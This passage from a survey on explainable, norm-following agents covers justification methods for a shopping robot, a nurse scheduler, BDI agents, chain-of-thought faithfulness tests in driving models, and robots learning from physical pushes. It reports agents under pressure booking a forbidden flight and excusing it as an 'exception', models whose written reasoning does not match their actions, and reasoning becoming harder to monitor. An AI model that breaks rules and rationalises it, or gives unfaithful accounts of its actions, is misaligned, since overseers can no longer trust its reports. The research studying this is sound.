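Langley requires these explanations to be faithful. The agent therefore has to compare its options while it plans, record why it preferred one and, when someone asks, find the relevant part of that record and put it into words. He suggests that norms may need no extra mechanisms, because a planner can treat them as further goals. If so, any agent that can explain itself and follow norms can also justify itself. He presents this as a hypothesis to test, since norms may need richer explanations than goals do.

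### A robot with money for one item

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, applied Langley's definition to a simulated robot in a version of ShopWorld, the toy shop from the 2017 critique. The shop sells a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot's owner wants both, but the robot can afford only one. It has two rules, which apply to each item separately:

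- always not (leave the shop and hold the item and not have bought it)
- eventually (leave the shop and hold the item)

The first rule forbids stealing, and the second requires the robot to bring everything home. A plan's violation cost for a rule is the number of items for which the rule fails, so every plan gets a pair of numbers, one for each rule. (The method for learning norms from behaviour counted time steps instead.)

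| Plan | Items stolen | Items missing |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Leave empty-handed | 0 | 2 |
| Buy one item and take the other without paying | 1 | 0 |
| Take both without paying | 2 | 0 |

The rule against stealing has the higher priority, so the robot compares the first numbers and looks at the second only if the first are equal. Buying one item, at (0, 1), beats leaving empty-handed, at (0, 2), and both beat any plan that involves theft. The two plans at (0, 1) tie, and the robot happens to buy the glasses.

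The robot trades off rules of the same priority by their weights, as in Kasenberg's 2018 method. Suppose a theft has a weight of 3 and each item left behind has a weight of 1. A robot can pay for five items but carry only one by hand. Stealing the shop's trolley would let it bring home the other four. The theft has a weight of 3 and leaving four items behind has a total weight of 4, so the robot steals the trolley. If the rule against theft has a higher priority, the robot leaves the trolley alone however many items it has to abandon. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) points out that designers could imitate a priority with a very large weight, but they may not know in advance how many objects the robot will encounter.

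### Four answers to "why?"

A contrastive explanation needs an alternative to compare the action with, and people often don't mention one. Kasenberg and colleagues have the robot find it as follows:

1. The robot checks whether the premise of the question is true. If it isn't, the robot corrects the person.
2. It checks whether any plan could have made the premise false. If none could, it answers that the alternative was impossible.
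3. It adds the opposite of the premise to its rules, at a priority above all the others, and plans again. This produces the best plan in which the premise is false.
4. It compares the violations in that plan with those in what it actually did.

| Question | Best alternative | Answer, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Why didn't you buy anything? | None needed | It did buy something: the glasses |
| Why didn't you buy everything? | None exists | That was impossible |
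| Why did you buy the glasses? | Buy the watch: (0, 1) | It could have avoided this without breaking a more important rule |
| Why didn't you leave with everything? | Buy one item and steal the other: (1, 0) | It could have, but only by breaking a more important rule |

The person can then ask counterfactual questions about what would have happened otherwise. If they ask how the robot could have left with everything, it describes picking up both items and paying only for the watch. If they ask what would have been worse about that, it answers that leaving with unpaid glasses is worse than leaving without the watch. The 2020 version also works out the smallest set of facts that proves a violation. In the theft example, the robot has left the shop, is holding the glasses and hasn't bought them. The robot doesn't mention these facts in its answers, but someone who doubted an answer could check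 them.

The robot's answer depends on how the person words the question. If they ask why it didn't bring everything, the robot cites the rule against stealing. It has no rule to cite when they ask why it didn't bring the watch, because the best alternative is to buy the watch instead of the glasses, and that plan is just as good as the one it followed. Both answers are true, and someone who especially wanted the watch would need both.

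The fixed wording can also mislead. If the owner asks why the robot bought anything at all, the best alternative is to leave empty-handed, at (0, 2), which is worse than (0, 1) because it breaks the same rule twice instead of once. But the robot uses one stock phrase whenever the alternative is worse, so it would answer that buying nothing would have broken "more important rules". The owner would find out that no such rules are involved only by asking which ones the robot meant.

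### Turning a formula into a sentence

The robot stores the rule against stealing as a formula, and a program turns it into English in several steps:

1. It moves "not" to the front. The rule now denies that there is any item with which the robot eventually leaves while holding it unpaid.
2. It chooses a main verb. Positive statements come before negative ones and actions come before states, so the verb is "leave the store".
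3. It attaches the other statements to this verb, with "while" for holding the item and "which" for not having bought it.
4. It replaces the symbol for the item with "anything" and drops "eventually", which English speakers usually take for granted.
5. It puts the "not" back and adds "must", because this is a rule.

The result is "I must not leave the store while holding anything which I have not bought".

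The second rule tells the robot to bring as many items as possible, but in English the rule becomes that the robot must leave with everything. Kasenberg and colleagues chose the simpler wording to keep sentences short. As a result, when someone asks which rules the robot broke, it says that it left without the watch, even though it did as well as anyone could with the money.

The program handles only rules that begin with "always" or "eventually" and contain no other operators for time and no "or". These limits exclude the rule about shutting the fridge straight after opening it, and both of the norms in the corridor puzzle that Arnold and colleagues used to argue against IRL. Kasenberg and colleagues expect to cover many more formulas but doubt that every formula has a coherent English equivalent.

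### What 89 readers thought

To evaluate the robot's answers, the researchers asked 89 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to read five transcripts each and rate three statements. The researchers compared the answers with two other versions. In the deliberately vague version, when the robot was asked why it didn't leave with everything, it replied only that the alternative would have broken more important rules. The other version gave the same information as the full answers but stated the rules almost as raw formulas.

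| Statement | Norm-based answers against vague ones | Norm-based answers against raw formulas |
|---|---|---|
| "I understand what the robot is trying to communicate" | Better (p < .001) | Better (p < .001) |
| "I understand how the robot makes decisions" | Better (p = .001) | Better (p < .001) |
| "I trust this robot's ability to obey norms in a principled way" | Not significant (p = .060) | Better (p = .004) |

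Kasenberg and colleagues conclude that the study confirmed their prediction of greater trust than with either alternative. At the usual significance threshold of p < .05, however, their figures support this only for the comparison with the raw formulas.

The second statement measures whether people felt that they understood the robot. Nobody had to predict what it would do in another shop or with more money. The capture-the-flag experiments are a reason to treat these ratings with caution. The shopping robot's rules are much simpler, so people may well have understood them, but the ratings don't show whether they did.

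The full answers also differed from the vague ones in more than naming the norm. They came with follow-up questions about what the robot would have done and which rules it would have broken, so readers had more information. In one case the vague version was arguably clearer. It explained the choice of the glasses with "For no rule-related reason", which is correct. Kasenberg and colleagues warn in their 2020 paper that the study shouldn't count as evidence for the method of finding alternatives, because all three versions relied on it. The study mainly tested how to word the answers.

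### Penalties a scheduler avoided

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) uses a similar procedure for an agent that schedules hospital nurses. The agent has 20 policies, each with a penalty for breaking it, and looks for a schedule with the lowest penalties. A manager picks a question from a template, such as why Zelda has 3 February off. The program forbids that assignment, searches for a new schedule and reports which policies the new one breaks. In this case Zelda would lose her preferred day off.

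The penalties work like weights without priorities. An understaffed shift adds 5 penalty points plus 1 for each missing nurse, while ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3. Merhout and Inclezan penalized understaffing more heavily because it threatens the hospital's operations. But if the penalties add up, leaving a night shift one nurse short adds 6 points and ignoring three nurses' preferences adds 9, so the agent would leave the shift short. Giving staffing a higher priority would prevent this, but the agent would then ignore any number of preferences to fill one place.

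In a second example, the explanation claims too much. The manager asks why Howard doesn't have the day shift on 8 February. The program stops its unfinished search for an alternative after five seconds and uses the latest schedule found, in which Yanni has to work a night shift against her wishes. It then reports that "all possible schedules" with Howard on days would break a policy, which an unfinished search can't establish. The program adds a note that other schedules may break different policies, but there might also be one that breaks none. A manager who believed the explanation could wrongly tell Howard that Yanni's preference kept him off the day shift.

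Twelve people read both explanations, and nine said each made sense right away. Three wanted more information about Zelda's schedule, and five wanted more about Howard's. The survey didn't compare these explanations with any other kind, or ask whether readers had noticed the problem with the answer about Howard.

### Leaving out what both options share

Many agents plan with beliefs, desires and intentions, an architecture that researchers call BDI. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, describes one that wants coffee. It can use a staff card to get poor free coffee from the kitchen, use a pod in Ann's office if Ann is there, or buy good coffee from a shop. Suppose it fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. A full answer to why it fetched the card has six parts:

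- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had a card of its own.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann wasn't in her office.
- It preferred using its own card to borrowing one.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the person asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer needs only two facts, that it had a card and that it preferred to use its own. The method drops whatever doesn't help explain that choice. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated agents, full explanations got longer as agents became more complicated, but the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length.

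Winikoff tested the explanations on people using descriptions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. After he removed inattentive and inconsistent participants, 104 remained. Some saw full explanations, some contrastive ones and some none. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones for both machines, by about half a point on a five-point scale. Trust without an explanation fell in between and didn't differ significantly from either. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the machine had done the right thing than people who read no explanation.

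People preferred the shorter version in two scenarios and the full version in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. In one scenario where they preferred the full version, a robot turned a pancake with a spatula. The short explanation was that it had a spatula, which is a good answer to why it didn't toss the pancake but leaves out that the first side was done. Winikoff suspects that people weren't thinking about tossing, and recommends letting them state the alternative they have in mind. This would also help the shopping robot's owner, who may be thinking of the watch when the robot's explanation addresses theft.

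These explanations also don't distinguish a norm from a taste. "I prefer my own card" could mean that the agent finds borrowing inconvenient, or that the office forbids it. The shopping robot's answers make this distinction because its rules are labelled as rules.

### When two norms conflict

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports experiments on how 3,596 people responded to robots that had to break one norm to uphold another. Justifications, which named the norm or value the robot had upheld, reduced disapproval and restored trust more than mere explanations did, even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. These people still blamed the robot for its choice but gave it credit for being able to make such decisions.

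This is the best evidence here for naming the norm, but it is also a reason for caution, because if a justification wins over people who disagree with the decision, a false one might too. According to *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), language-model agents tend to cite their safety rules under little pressure, but under more pressure they start to construct explanations that excuse their actions.

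An agent that has to choose between norms must be able to recognise an action as forbidden and still take it. Alcaraz describes an older design, the Normative Agent Architecture, that labels forbidden actions instead of removing them from the agent's options, so the agent can still refer to them in an explanation. If it breaks one rule to keep another, it can name both. The shopping robot can also name both rules because it counts violations of each. An explanation such as "I left the watch because I could only have taken it by stealing" tells the owner what they lost and why.

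The owner might then ask why stealing is worse than coming home without the watch. The robot can only repeat that it is. According to Knoks and Slavkovik, one can explain why an action is right by pointing to a consideration in its favour, such as that people are dying and need a doctor. Explaining why that consideration counts is harder because it takes an ethical theory, and people with quite different theories may agree on the action. The owner is asking this harder question. The robot's priorities record somebody's answer to it but not their reasons, so the owner would have to ask whoever set the priorities.

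Fixed priorities also leave out much of what people take into account. Langley lists several open problems, including norms whose importance varies with the situation and mitigating factors that make a violation more acceptable without making it less serious. In his hospital example, speeding is just as dangerous when the passenger is ill. A robot that lowered the weight on speeding whenever it carried a patient would make the right decision, but it might wrongly explain that speeding had become a minor matter.

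### When the action was also impossible

Sometimes a robot has two reasons for not doing something. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues give the example of a woman who asks a robot to bring her a colleague's backpack so she can try to guess his laptop password. Helping her would be wrong, and the robot's arms are also too weak to lift the bag. If it mentions only its arms, she may conclude that it would have helped if it were stronger. If it mentions only the norm, she may think it can lift backpacks.

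People in one study considered nine commands to a robot, ranging from pushing an empty cup onto someone to throwing hot coffee at her, and said which replies they preferred. The results suggest that robots should consistently mention the norm when they refuse, and in some situations also mention the physical limitation. The study covered refusals given before acting, but the same concern applies to explanations given afterwards.

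The shopping robot gets this wrong because it checks whether the alternative was possible before it compares violations, and stops if it was impossible. Suppose the watch were locked in a case the robot couldn't open, and the owner asked why it hadn't taken the watch without paying. The robot would answer that this was impossible and wouldn't mention stealing. Its designers could fix this by making it check the rules first. But the case counts against Langley's hypothesis, because this robot can follow norms and explain itself and still gives a poor justification. It also needs a way to decide which of several true reasons matters to the person.

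The answer "impossible" is incomplete because the method doesn't work out what made the alternative impossible. An owner who asks why the robot didn't buy both items would learn more from hearing that it had too little money.

### When the robot made a mistake

Kasenberg and colleagues assume that the robot knows exactly how its world works and always carries out the best plan, so their method doesn't cover cases in which the alternative would have been better. Suppose the till rejects the robot's payment for the glasses and the robot doesn't notice. It has stolen one item and failed to bring another, so its violations are (1, 1), but it still counts them as (0, 1). When the owner asks which rules it broke, it mentions only the missing watch.

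If the agent later learns about the payment, it needs to give a different kind of answer, that it left without paying because it believed it had paid. This explains the theft without justifying it. A BDI agent could give such an answer more easily, since it can already list beliefs among its reasons.

How the robot responds after doing wrong also matters. *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, compared apologies, denials and offers of compensation. Denial caused more discomfort than the other two, whether the robot had failed through incompetence or a lack of integrity. The shopping robot wouldn't mean to deny anything, but an owner who has just heard from the shop about the unpaid glasses could easily take its answer as a denial.

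The method also slows down as rules are added, because its running time grows exponentially with the number of rules. Kasenberg and colleagues call the planner "impractical for nontrivial domains" on their conference poster.

### When chance caused the harm

In an unpredictable world, the outcome of a decision doesn't reliably show whether the decision was good. Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024), in *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, examine this with a simulated robot that searches a grid for a missing person. Finding the person is worth 500 points, visiting a place the user has marked is worth 3, and rewards count for less the later they come. The robot finds the person in a far corner. The user, who now knows where the person was, asks why the robot didn't visit the marked place and then go straight to that corner.

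On this occasion the user's route would have been better, scoring 334 against the robot's 270. But when the search began, the person could have been anywhere. Kraske and colleagues therefore average over all the possible locations:

robot's plan: 500 × 0.731 + 3 × 0.036 ≈ 366

user's route: 500 × 0.296 + 3 × 0.684 ≈ 150

The decimals are the average number of times each plan reaches the person or the marked place, again with later visits counting for less. In words, the user's route reaches the marked place far more often but reaches the person less than half as often. Kraske and colleagues wrote their sample explanations by hand. They acknowledge that the comparison treats the user's route as fixed, whereas a real rescuer would change direction after a sighting. The alternative in the explanation may therefore be worse than the one the user had in mind.

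Someone who has suffered harm may still want to know whether the robot could have prevented it. *ACTER* (2024), a method for explaining failures such as car crashes, separates chance events from the agent's actions. A developer who knows how the chance events turned out can replay the crash with those events fixed and see whether different actions would have avoided it.

Both questions can arise from one accident. Suppose the coffee arm has a 2% chance of a spill on the long route and a 10% chance on the short one. It takes the long route, somebody bumps into it, and the coffee lands on a laptop. Nobody was standing by the short route, so taking it would have avoided this spill, but a spill was five times as likely on that route. The arm should give both facts and explain that it chose the long route because of the rule about keeping coffee off laptops.

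Strict priorities also cause problems when outcomes are uncertain. Kasenberg and colleagues' planner can handle probabilities, although their explanation method can't. The planner compares the average number of violations at each priority. Suppose the shop's till fails to register one payment in a million. Buying the glasses now scores (0.000001, 1) and leaving empty-handed scores (0, 2). The rule against stealing has priority, so the robot leaves with nothing, and it could truthfully explain that buying the glasses risked breaking a more important rule. If the designers gave both rules the same priority but weighted a theft 1,000 times as heavily as a missing item, buying would score 1.001 and leaving would score 2, so the robot would buy the glasses. But then enough missing items would again outweigh a theft.

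## Testing whether the stated reason produced the action

The calculating customer in ShopWorld pays for the trinket because the shop catches thieves too often for stealing to be worthwhile. Suppose a language model learns to shop from recordings of such customers, and learns to talk from honest people. When someone asks why it paid, it may answer that people must pay for what they take. The norm is real and most listeners would accept the answer, but the model would still steal the trinket if the shop's cameras broke.

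The answer is plausible, meaning that people who hear it find it convincing, but it isn't faithful, because the norm didn't produce the payment. Asking people can establish only whether an explanation is plausible, so that is all the 89 readers of the shopping robot's transcripts could judge. Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires experimenting on the agent.

### Changing the reason and watching the action

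Suppose the coffee arm takes the long route and explains that a laptop is on the short one. An experimenter can remove the laptop and run the arm again. If the arm still takes the long route, the laptop probably wasn't the reason. If it now takes the short route, the laptop mattered, but perhaps only as an obstacle of a certain size. Putting a large book in the same place would help test that.

A good test also changes things that the explanation leaves out. The shopping agent cited a norm that applies whether or not anyone is watching, so the experimenter can lower the chance of getting caught from 0.4 to 0.1. Stealing then brings an average reward of 50, while buying still brings 30. An agent that follows the norm will still buy the trinket, and one that maximises reward will steal it.

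Many agents now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. An experimenter can edit this text without changing the agent's surroundings. For example, if a robot arm carrying coffee writes that there is a laptop on the short route, the experimenter can change this to "the short route is clear". If the arm acts on its text, it will then carry the coffee past the laptop, even though its camera can see the laptop.

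Removing the laptop shows whether it affected the robot arm's movement, and editing the arm's explanation shows whether the explanation did. The movement can change in the first test but not in the second, because the arm's movement and explanation may each respond to the laptop separately. If the arm composes its explanation only after it has moved, the explanation can't have caused the movement, so the laptop test is the relevant one.

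### Driving models that write before they steer

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* to models that take in camera images, write out reasoning and then output a path for a car. They distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose the path. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. A car might change lanes and explain that a fallen tree blocks its lane. If that explanation is faithful, the car should stay in its lane when the tree is removed from the scene.

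Their model writes a description of the scene, a justification for its next move, and the name of a manoeuvre, such as "keep lane" or "yield". On their strictest definition, the scene may influence the path only through this text. If an experimenter overwrites one step, everything after it must follow from the new version. For the last step, this means

P(path | do(manoeuvre = "turn right"), scene) = P(path | manoeuvre = "turn right")

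where "do" means that the experimenter sets the manoeuvre instead of letting the model choose it. The car must then turn right even if its own reasoning pointed straight ahead.

No useful car could meet this definition exactly. "Turn right" doesn't specify how sharp the bend is, so a car that steered by those words alone would soon hit a kerb. In a workable version, the text would determine the manoeuvre, and the camera input would determine details such as how sharply to turn.

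Foutter and colleagues consider such interventions impractical to train on, so they check whether the parts of the output agree with one another.

| What the check compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Scene and description | The light is red, but the description has it green |
| Description and justification | The description has an empty road, but the justification is a pedestrian |
| Justification and manoeuvre | The justification is a stopped car ahead, but the manoeuvre is to speed up |
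| Manoeuvre and path | The manoeuvre is to yield, but the path keeps the same speed |
| Justification and path | The justification is a need to slow down for a cyclist, but the path speeds up |

The output counts as consistent only if it passes all five checks. A car that writes "yield" and speeds up evidently wasn't acting on what it wrote. Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful model passes every check, but they assume that each step follows sensibly from the one before. If a car mistakes a shadow for a cyclist, reports a cyclist and brakes because of it, it has given its true reason for braking but still fails the check on the scene. A failure on that check may therefore come from poor perception rather than an unfaithful explanation.

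Passing all five checks doesn't establish faithfulness either. A model can pick its path directly from the image and produce text consistent with that path. In that case, editing the text wouldn't change where the car goes.

### Better driving without better reasons

Developers usually train these models in two stages. The model first learns to copy human drivers, with written reasoning attached. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for results, such as staying close to the path an expert took. Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo, an open-source family of driving models, after each stage on 200 samples. An annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each matched the scene, and the researchers recorded which version drove closer to the expert's path.

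The car's sideways position improved most reliably when the annotator preferred the later model's reasoning. But it also improved in some cases where the annotator preferred the earlier model's reasoning or where neither text matched the scene. When the two texts were similar, the car's position along the road improved about equally whether or not they matched the scene.

If the driving improves while the text stays the same, something other than the text must have improved. That might only be the steering, since a car can make the same turn more smoothly for the same stated reason. Some categories also have few cases among the 200 samples, and Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive.

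The researchers then tried rewarding consistency directly. They used Google's Gemini model to label examples for each of the five checks, and its labels matched the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. They trained a smaller model to reproduce these labels and used its outputs as part of the driving model's reward. They trained on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested on about 20,000 from Germany.

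| What training rewarded | Outputs that passed all five checks | Path error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (copying stage only) | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Path accuracy | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Agreement with the experts' reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Path accuracy and the five checks | 61.4% | 4.32 |

Compared with rewarding path accuracy alone, rewarding the five checks gained 18 percentage points but increased path error by about 4%. It gained 4 points over rewarding models for matching experts' reasoning. Rewarding path accuracy also made the models more consistent than copying did, so good driving and consistent reasoning are more closely related than the 200 samples suggested.

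Gemini both labelled the training examples and judged these results, so the model may partly have learned Gemini's idea of consistency. A model can also pass the consistency checks by inventing suitable reasons for its path, and rewarding it for passing could make it better at inventing them. The percentages can't rule this out because they come from those checks, not from editing the models' text.

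In another experiment, the researchers used Gemini to add hazards, such as a fire in the road or a falling cyclist, to 66 of the German scenes. One model wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then sped up. Alpamayo planned to yield but steered without braking.

The model trained for consistency did slightly better than the others. Its path responded properly in about 21 scenes and its reasoning in about 12. It both reacted properly and correctly attributed its reaction to the hazard in only five scenes, compared with three for Alpamayo. The claim that training for faithfulness made the model 1.6 times as responsive is based on this comparison. If the model's path and reasoning had responded independently, both would have been right in about four scenes by chance.

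### Deciding whether to speak

Many agents can choose to do nothing, and people may later want to know why they did. For example, an assistant listening to a meeting may stay silent while the group agrees on the wrong deadline. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied decisions about whether to speak in about 16,000 synthetic conversations, where the assistant should speak at roughly 13% of the decision points. They used Qwen3-8B, a small language model that can reason in writing before deciding or decide immediately.

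To test whether the model's reasoning affected its decisions, the researchers cut the reasoning off halfway, which changed 27.7% of decisions. Replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Without reasoning, this model speaks at almost every opportunity, so disrupting the text pushes it towards speaking regardless of what the text said. The 27.7% figure alone is therefore not good evidence that the model relies heavily on what it writes.

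The difference between the two figures better measures how much the content matters. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning preserved 12.6 percentage points more of the original decisions than filler did. Mendi and Bent call this effect modest but reliable. The difference may still overstate the effect, because strange filler could disrupt the model more than a missing half does.

They also trained simple classifiers to predict the decision from the model's internal activity. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, these did little better than a classifier that saw only the conversation. By the end they were nearly perfect. This is some evidence that the model hadn't decided in advance and then written an excuse. However, the finished text may contain the answer, and the classifiers could have picked it up from there.

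Mendi and Bent then tried to train the model to rely more on its reasoning. The model earned a bonus when it decided correctly and its complete reasoning led to a different decision from the first half alone. In three training runs, the effect of the content was between 6 and 11 points, no better than before. A model can earn this bonus by depending on the presence of a full-length text, regardless of its content. It also earns no bonus if the first few sentences of its reasoning already lead to the right decision.

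Reasoning also lowered accuracy. The score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to speaking when it is useful and staying silent when it isn't.

| Model | Score | Useful moments missed | Silent moments interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, deciding at once | 0.096 | 3% | 99% |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 0.536 | 58% | 23% |
| Trained to decide at once | 0.620 | 8% | 28% |
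| The same trained model, reasoning first | 0.367 | 24% | 62% |
| Trained to reason first, with the bonus | 0.549 | 47% | 25% |

Reasoning helped the untrained model a great deal. But training improved the model that decides immediately and did little for the one that reasons first. A developer who wants the assistant to catch mistakes would choose the model that decides immediately, which leaves no reasoning to inspect.

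The researchers also needed to know which reasons the model gave. Two people sorted 120 of its explanations into five kinds of reason or "none", and agreed on only 38%. If readers can't agree on what reason an agent gave, it is hard to test whether that reason produced the decision.

### Excuses that are true

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* found that agents under pressure made excuses for their violations. In one example, an agent has to get a traveller to Tokyo by 09:00 without booking a flight, but finds that the fastest train will arrive five hours late. The agent refuses to book a flight, because the policy forbids it, unless the task emphasises urgency. In that case, it decides that it must put the traveller's arrival first and books a flight "as an exception".

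This explanation passes the basic test, even though it looks unfaithful. The goal, the rule and the trains are the same in both versions, and urgency, the reason the agent gave, made the difference. The explanation fails as a justification because nobody had given the agent permission to make exceptions. Langley's driver, who ran red lights to get a friend to hospital, also appealed to an emergency. No experiment on the agent can settle whether an emergency excuses breaking a rule, because that depends on what is at stake and who may grant exceptions.

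Across 1,000 tasks, GPT-4o met 71% of the applicable constraints under low pressure and 55% under high pressure, while its success rate rose from 61% to 69%. GPT-4o also judged how strongly each model rationalised its violations, and it rated its own rationalisation 4.6 out of 5. Asking it to criticise its own plan first raised this rating to 4.8 and didn't make it more compliant. The ratings aren't broken down by level of pressure, so the evidence that the reasoning changes under pressure comes mainly from paired cases like the Tokyo trip. GPT-4o and the other models tested are well behind current ones.

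A further experiment removed the suspected cause by using one model call to filter out urgent language and repeated error messages, and a separate call to plan. Under high pressure, this raised the share of constraints that Gemini 2.5 Pro met from 47% to 56%, but raised GPT-4o's share by less than two percentage points. Pressure signals therefore seem to explain some of Gemini's violations but very few of GPT-4o's.

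### Choosing a test for a purpose

Suppose the coffee arm avoids the short route whenever a laptop or a person is beside that route. Today both are there, and the arm explains its detour by mentioning only the laptop. If someone removes the laptop, the arm still goes the long way because of the person. It also goes the long way if only the laptop remains, so the laptop was enough to cause the detour, but the arm would have taken the detour without it.

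Comprehensiveness measures how far support for a decision falls when one removes what the explanation names. Sufficiency measures how much of that support remains when one keeps only what the explanation names. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that the two measures can rank a pair of explanations for the same decision in opposite orders.

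They argue that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can both be legitimate measures of faithfulness, because an explanation like "the laptop" is ambiguous. Comprehensiveness is the better test for somebody who wants the arm to take the short route and needs to know what to move. Sufficiency is better for an auditor who wants to know whether the arm would keep coffee away from a laptop when nobody is standing there.

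Shanklin and colleagues apply this to loan refusals in the United States, where lenders must tell applicants the principal reasons. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that splits the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2 points. A refusal notice with room for two reasons will therefore list late payments and inquiries.

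Correcting either factor in the joint effect would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. One purpose of these notices is to help people find errors, but if the lender's figure for credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. A lender could instead rank each factor by how much the score would change if only that factor changed. But if either of two factors is enough to trigger the same penalty, changing one makes no difference, so neither would appear on the notice. The same problem arises with the laptop and the person in the coffee arm example.

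Their analysis covers explanations that identify features of the input, not written reasoning, but a similar choice arises with the driving models. The model that learned to match experts' reasoning described the scene correctly in 77% of cases, against 69% for the model trained on the five checks. But the second model's path matched its justification more often, in 71% of cases against 65%. An investigator who wants to know what a car detected before a crash might prefer the first model, while a passenger who wants the car to do what it announces might prefer the second.

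### A planner that cites its own rules

The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models' visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what they do. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives reasons to expect this trend to continue as models become more capable.

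The shopping robot that Kasenberg and colleagues built in 2019 avoids this problem because it computes its answers from the same rules as its actions. If someone deletes the rule against stealing, the robot will leave with both the glasses and the watch, so the rule it cites does affect what it does. A coffee arm that compares routes by adding up a few named weights has the same advantage.

This guarantee covers the step from the rules and the robot's factual beliefs to the plan it chooses. It holds only if the program reports its calculations accurately. The hospital scheduler in Merhout and Inclezan's study used the same policies to plan and to explain, yet it output a claim about every possible schedule without finishing its search.

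The guarantee doesn't extend to perception. Suppose the arm's camera mistakes a closed laptop for a book. The arm carries coffee past it and explains that there was no laptop nearby. The explanation is faithful, because the arm did act on that information, but it is false. If a neural network supplies the planner's facts, someone has to test that network separately by changing the scene and checking whether the facts change too. A planner also can't cite anything it has no symbol for. It could give a fallen tree as the reason for a lane change only if someone had included a symbol for trees, or for obstacles in general.

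The guarantee also does not make the rules right. The robot that withholds water from someone choking at their desk can faithfully cite its rule about drinks, and its answer would at least show people which rule to change.

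## Correcting a robot's learned objective while it moves

If the coffee arm explains that it took the short route because its reward gives laptops no weight, someone still has to change that weight. An engineer could stop the arm and type in a new value, but a person who sees coffee heading for their laptop will push the arm away.

Most robot arms give way under a push and return to their planned path when the person lets go. This is called impedance control, and it makes the arm behave as if a spring tied it to its plan. It is safe, but if the arm is carrying a cup toward a laptop, a person who wants to keep the cup away from the laptop has to keep pushing until the cup is past it. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues argued that people usually push a robot because its objective is wrong, so the robot should treat the push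 as evidence about the objective and do the rest of the task differently. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of the method.

### From a push to new weights

A push acts for a moment at one point, whereas the reward scores whole trajectories. The robot therefore has to guess which trajectory the person had in mind. It does this as follows:

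1. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push, as if the path were an elastic band fixed at both ends. The point under the person's hand moves, and the points on either side move with it.
2. It adds up each feature along the planned path and along the bent one.
3. It changes each weight in proportion to the difference.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights and starts to follow it.

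The third step uses the rule

new weight = old weight + α × (feature on the bent path − feature on the planned path)

where α is the step size, which sets how much one push counts.

The rule comes from a version of the noisy choice model, in which people tend to choose corrections that bring a high reward for little effort. Losey and colleagues simplify the model so that it runs fast enough for a moving arm. For example, the robot keeps a single best guess at the weights instead of a probability for every possible value. They tested the effect of these simplifications in a simulation small enough to run the full calculation as well. The robot's normalised regret, which measures the reward it lost by not following the ideal path, was 0.62 with the simplifications and 0.55 with full probabilities.

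A simpler robot could follow the bent path without changing its weights. In a simulated trip past a laptop, this robot needed more corrections than one that learned, which kept clear of the laptop by itself after four corrections. New weights also affect parts of the path that nobody has touched, so a learning robot pushed away from one obstacle will also keep further from the next.

The robot replans the whole path from its starting point, including the part it has already covered. If it replanned from where the person had pushed it, the spring would go slack and the person would feel no resistance. They then couldn't tell by touch where the arm was heading or whether it needed another push.

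### Ten people and a cup

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people, all with technical backgrounds. The arm carried a cup at a tilt, too high above the table, or over a laptop, and the participants had to correct it. They did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that used impedance control. With the learning robot, they used less force and spent less time pushing, and the cup's path was closer to the right one. All three differences were statistically significant (p < .0001).

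The participants also rated both robots on seven-point scales, where higher is better.

| Scale | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| The robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| The robot worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| I could easily anticipate its response | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The last difference wasn't significant. One participant said that after a hard enough push the robot "would seem to fall into another mode" and then do things correctly. People got the behaviour they wanted but didn't find it any easier to predict what a push would do. This matters for accountability, because someone who doesn't know what their push taught the arm can hardly answer for it.

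The tasks were also easy to learn. The researchers decided what the right behaviour was and showed it to the participants beforehand. The robot had only one weight to adjust in each task, so it couldn't attribute a push to the wrong feature.

### Three pushes or four

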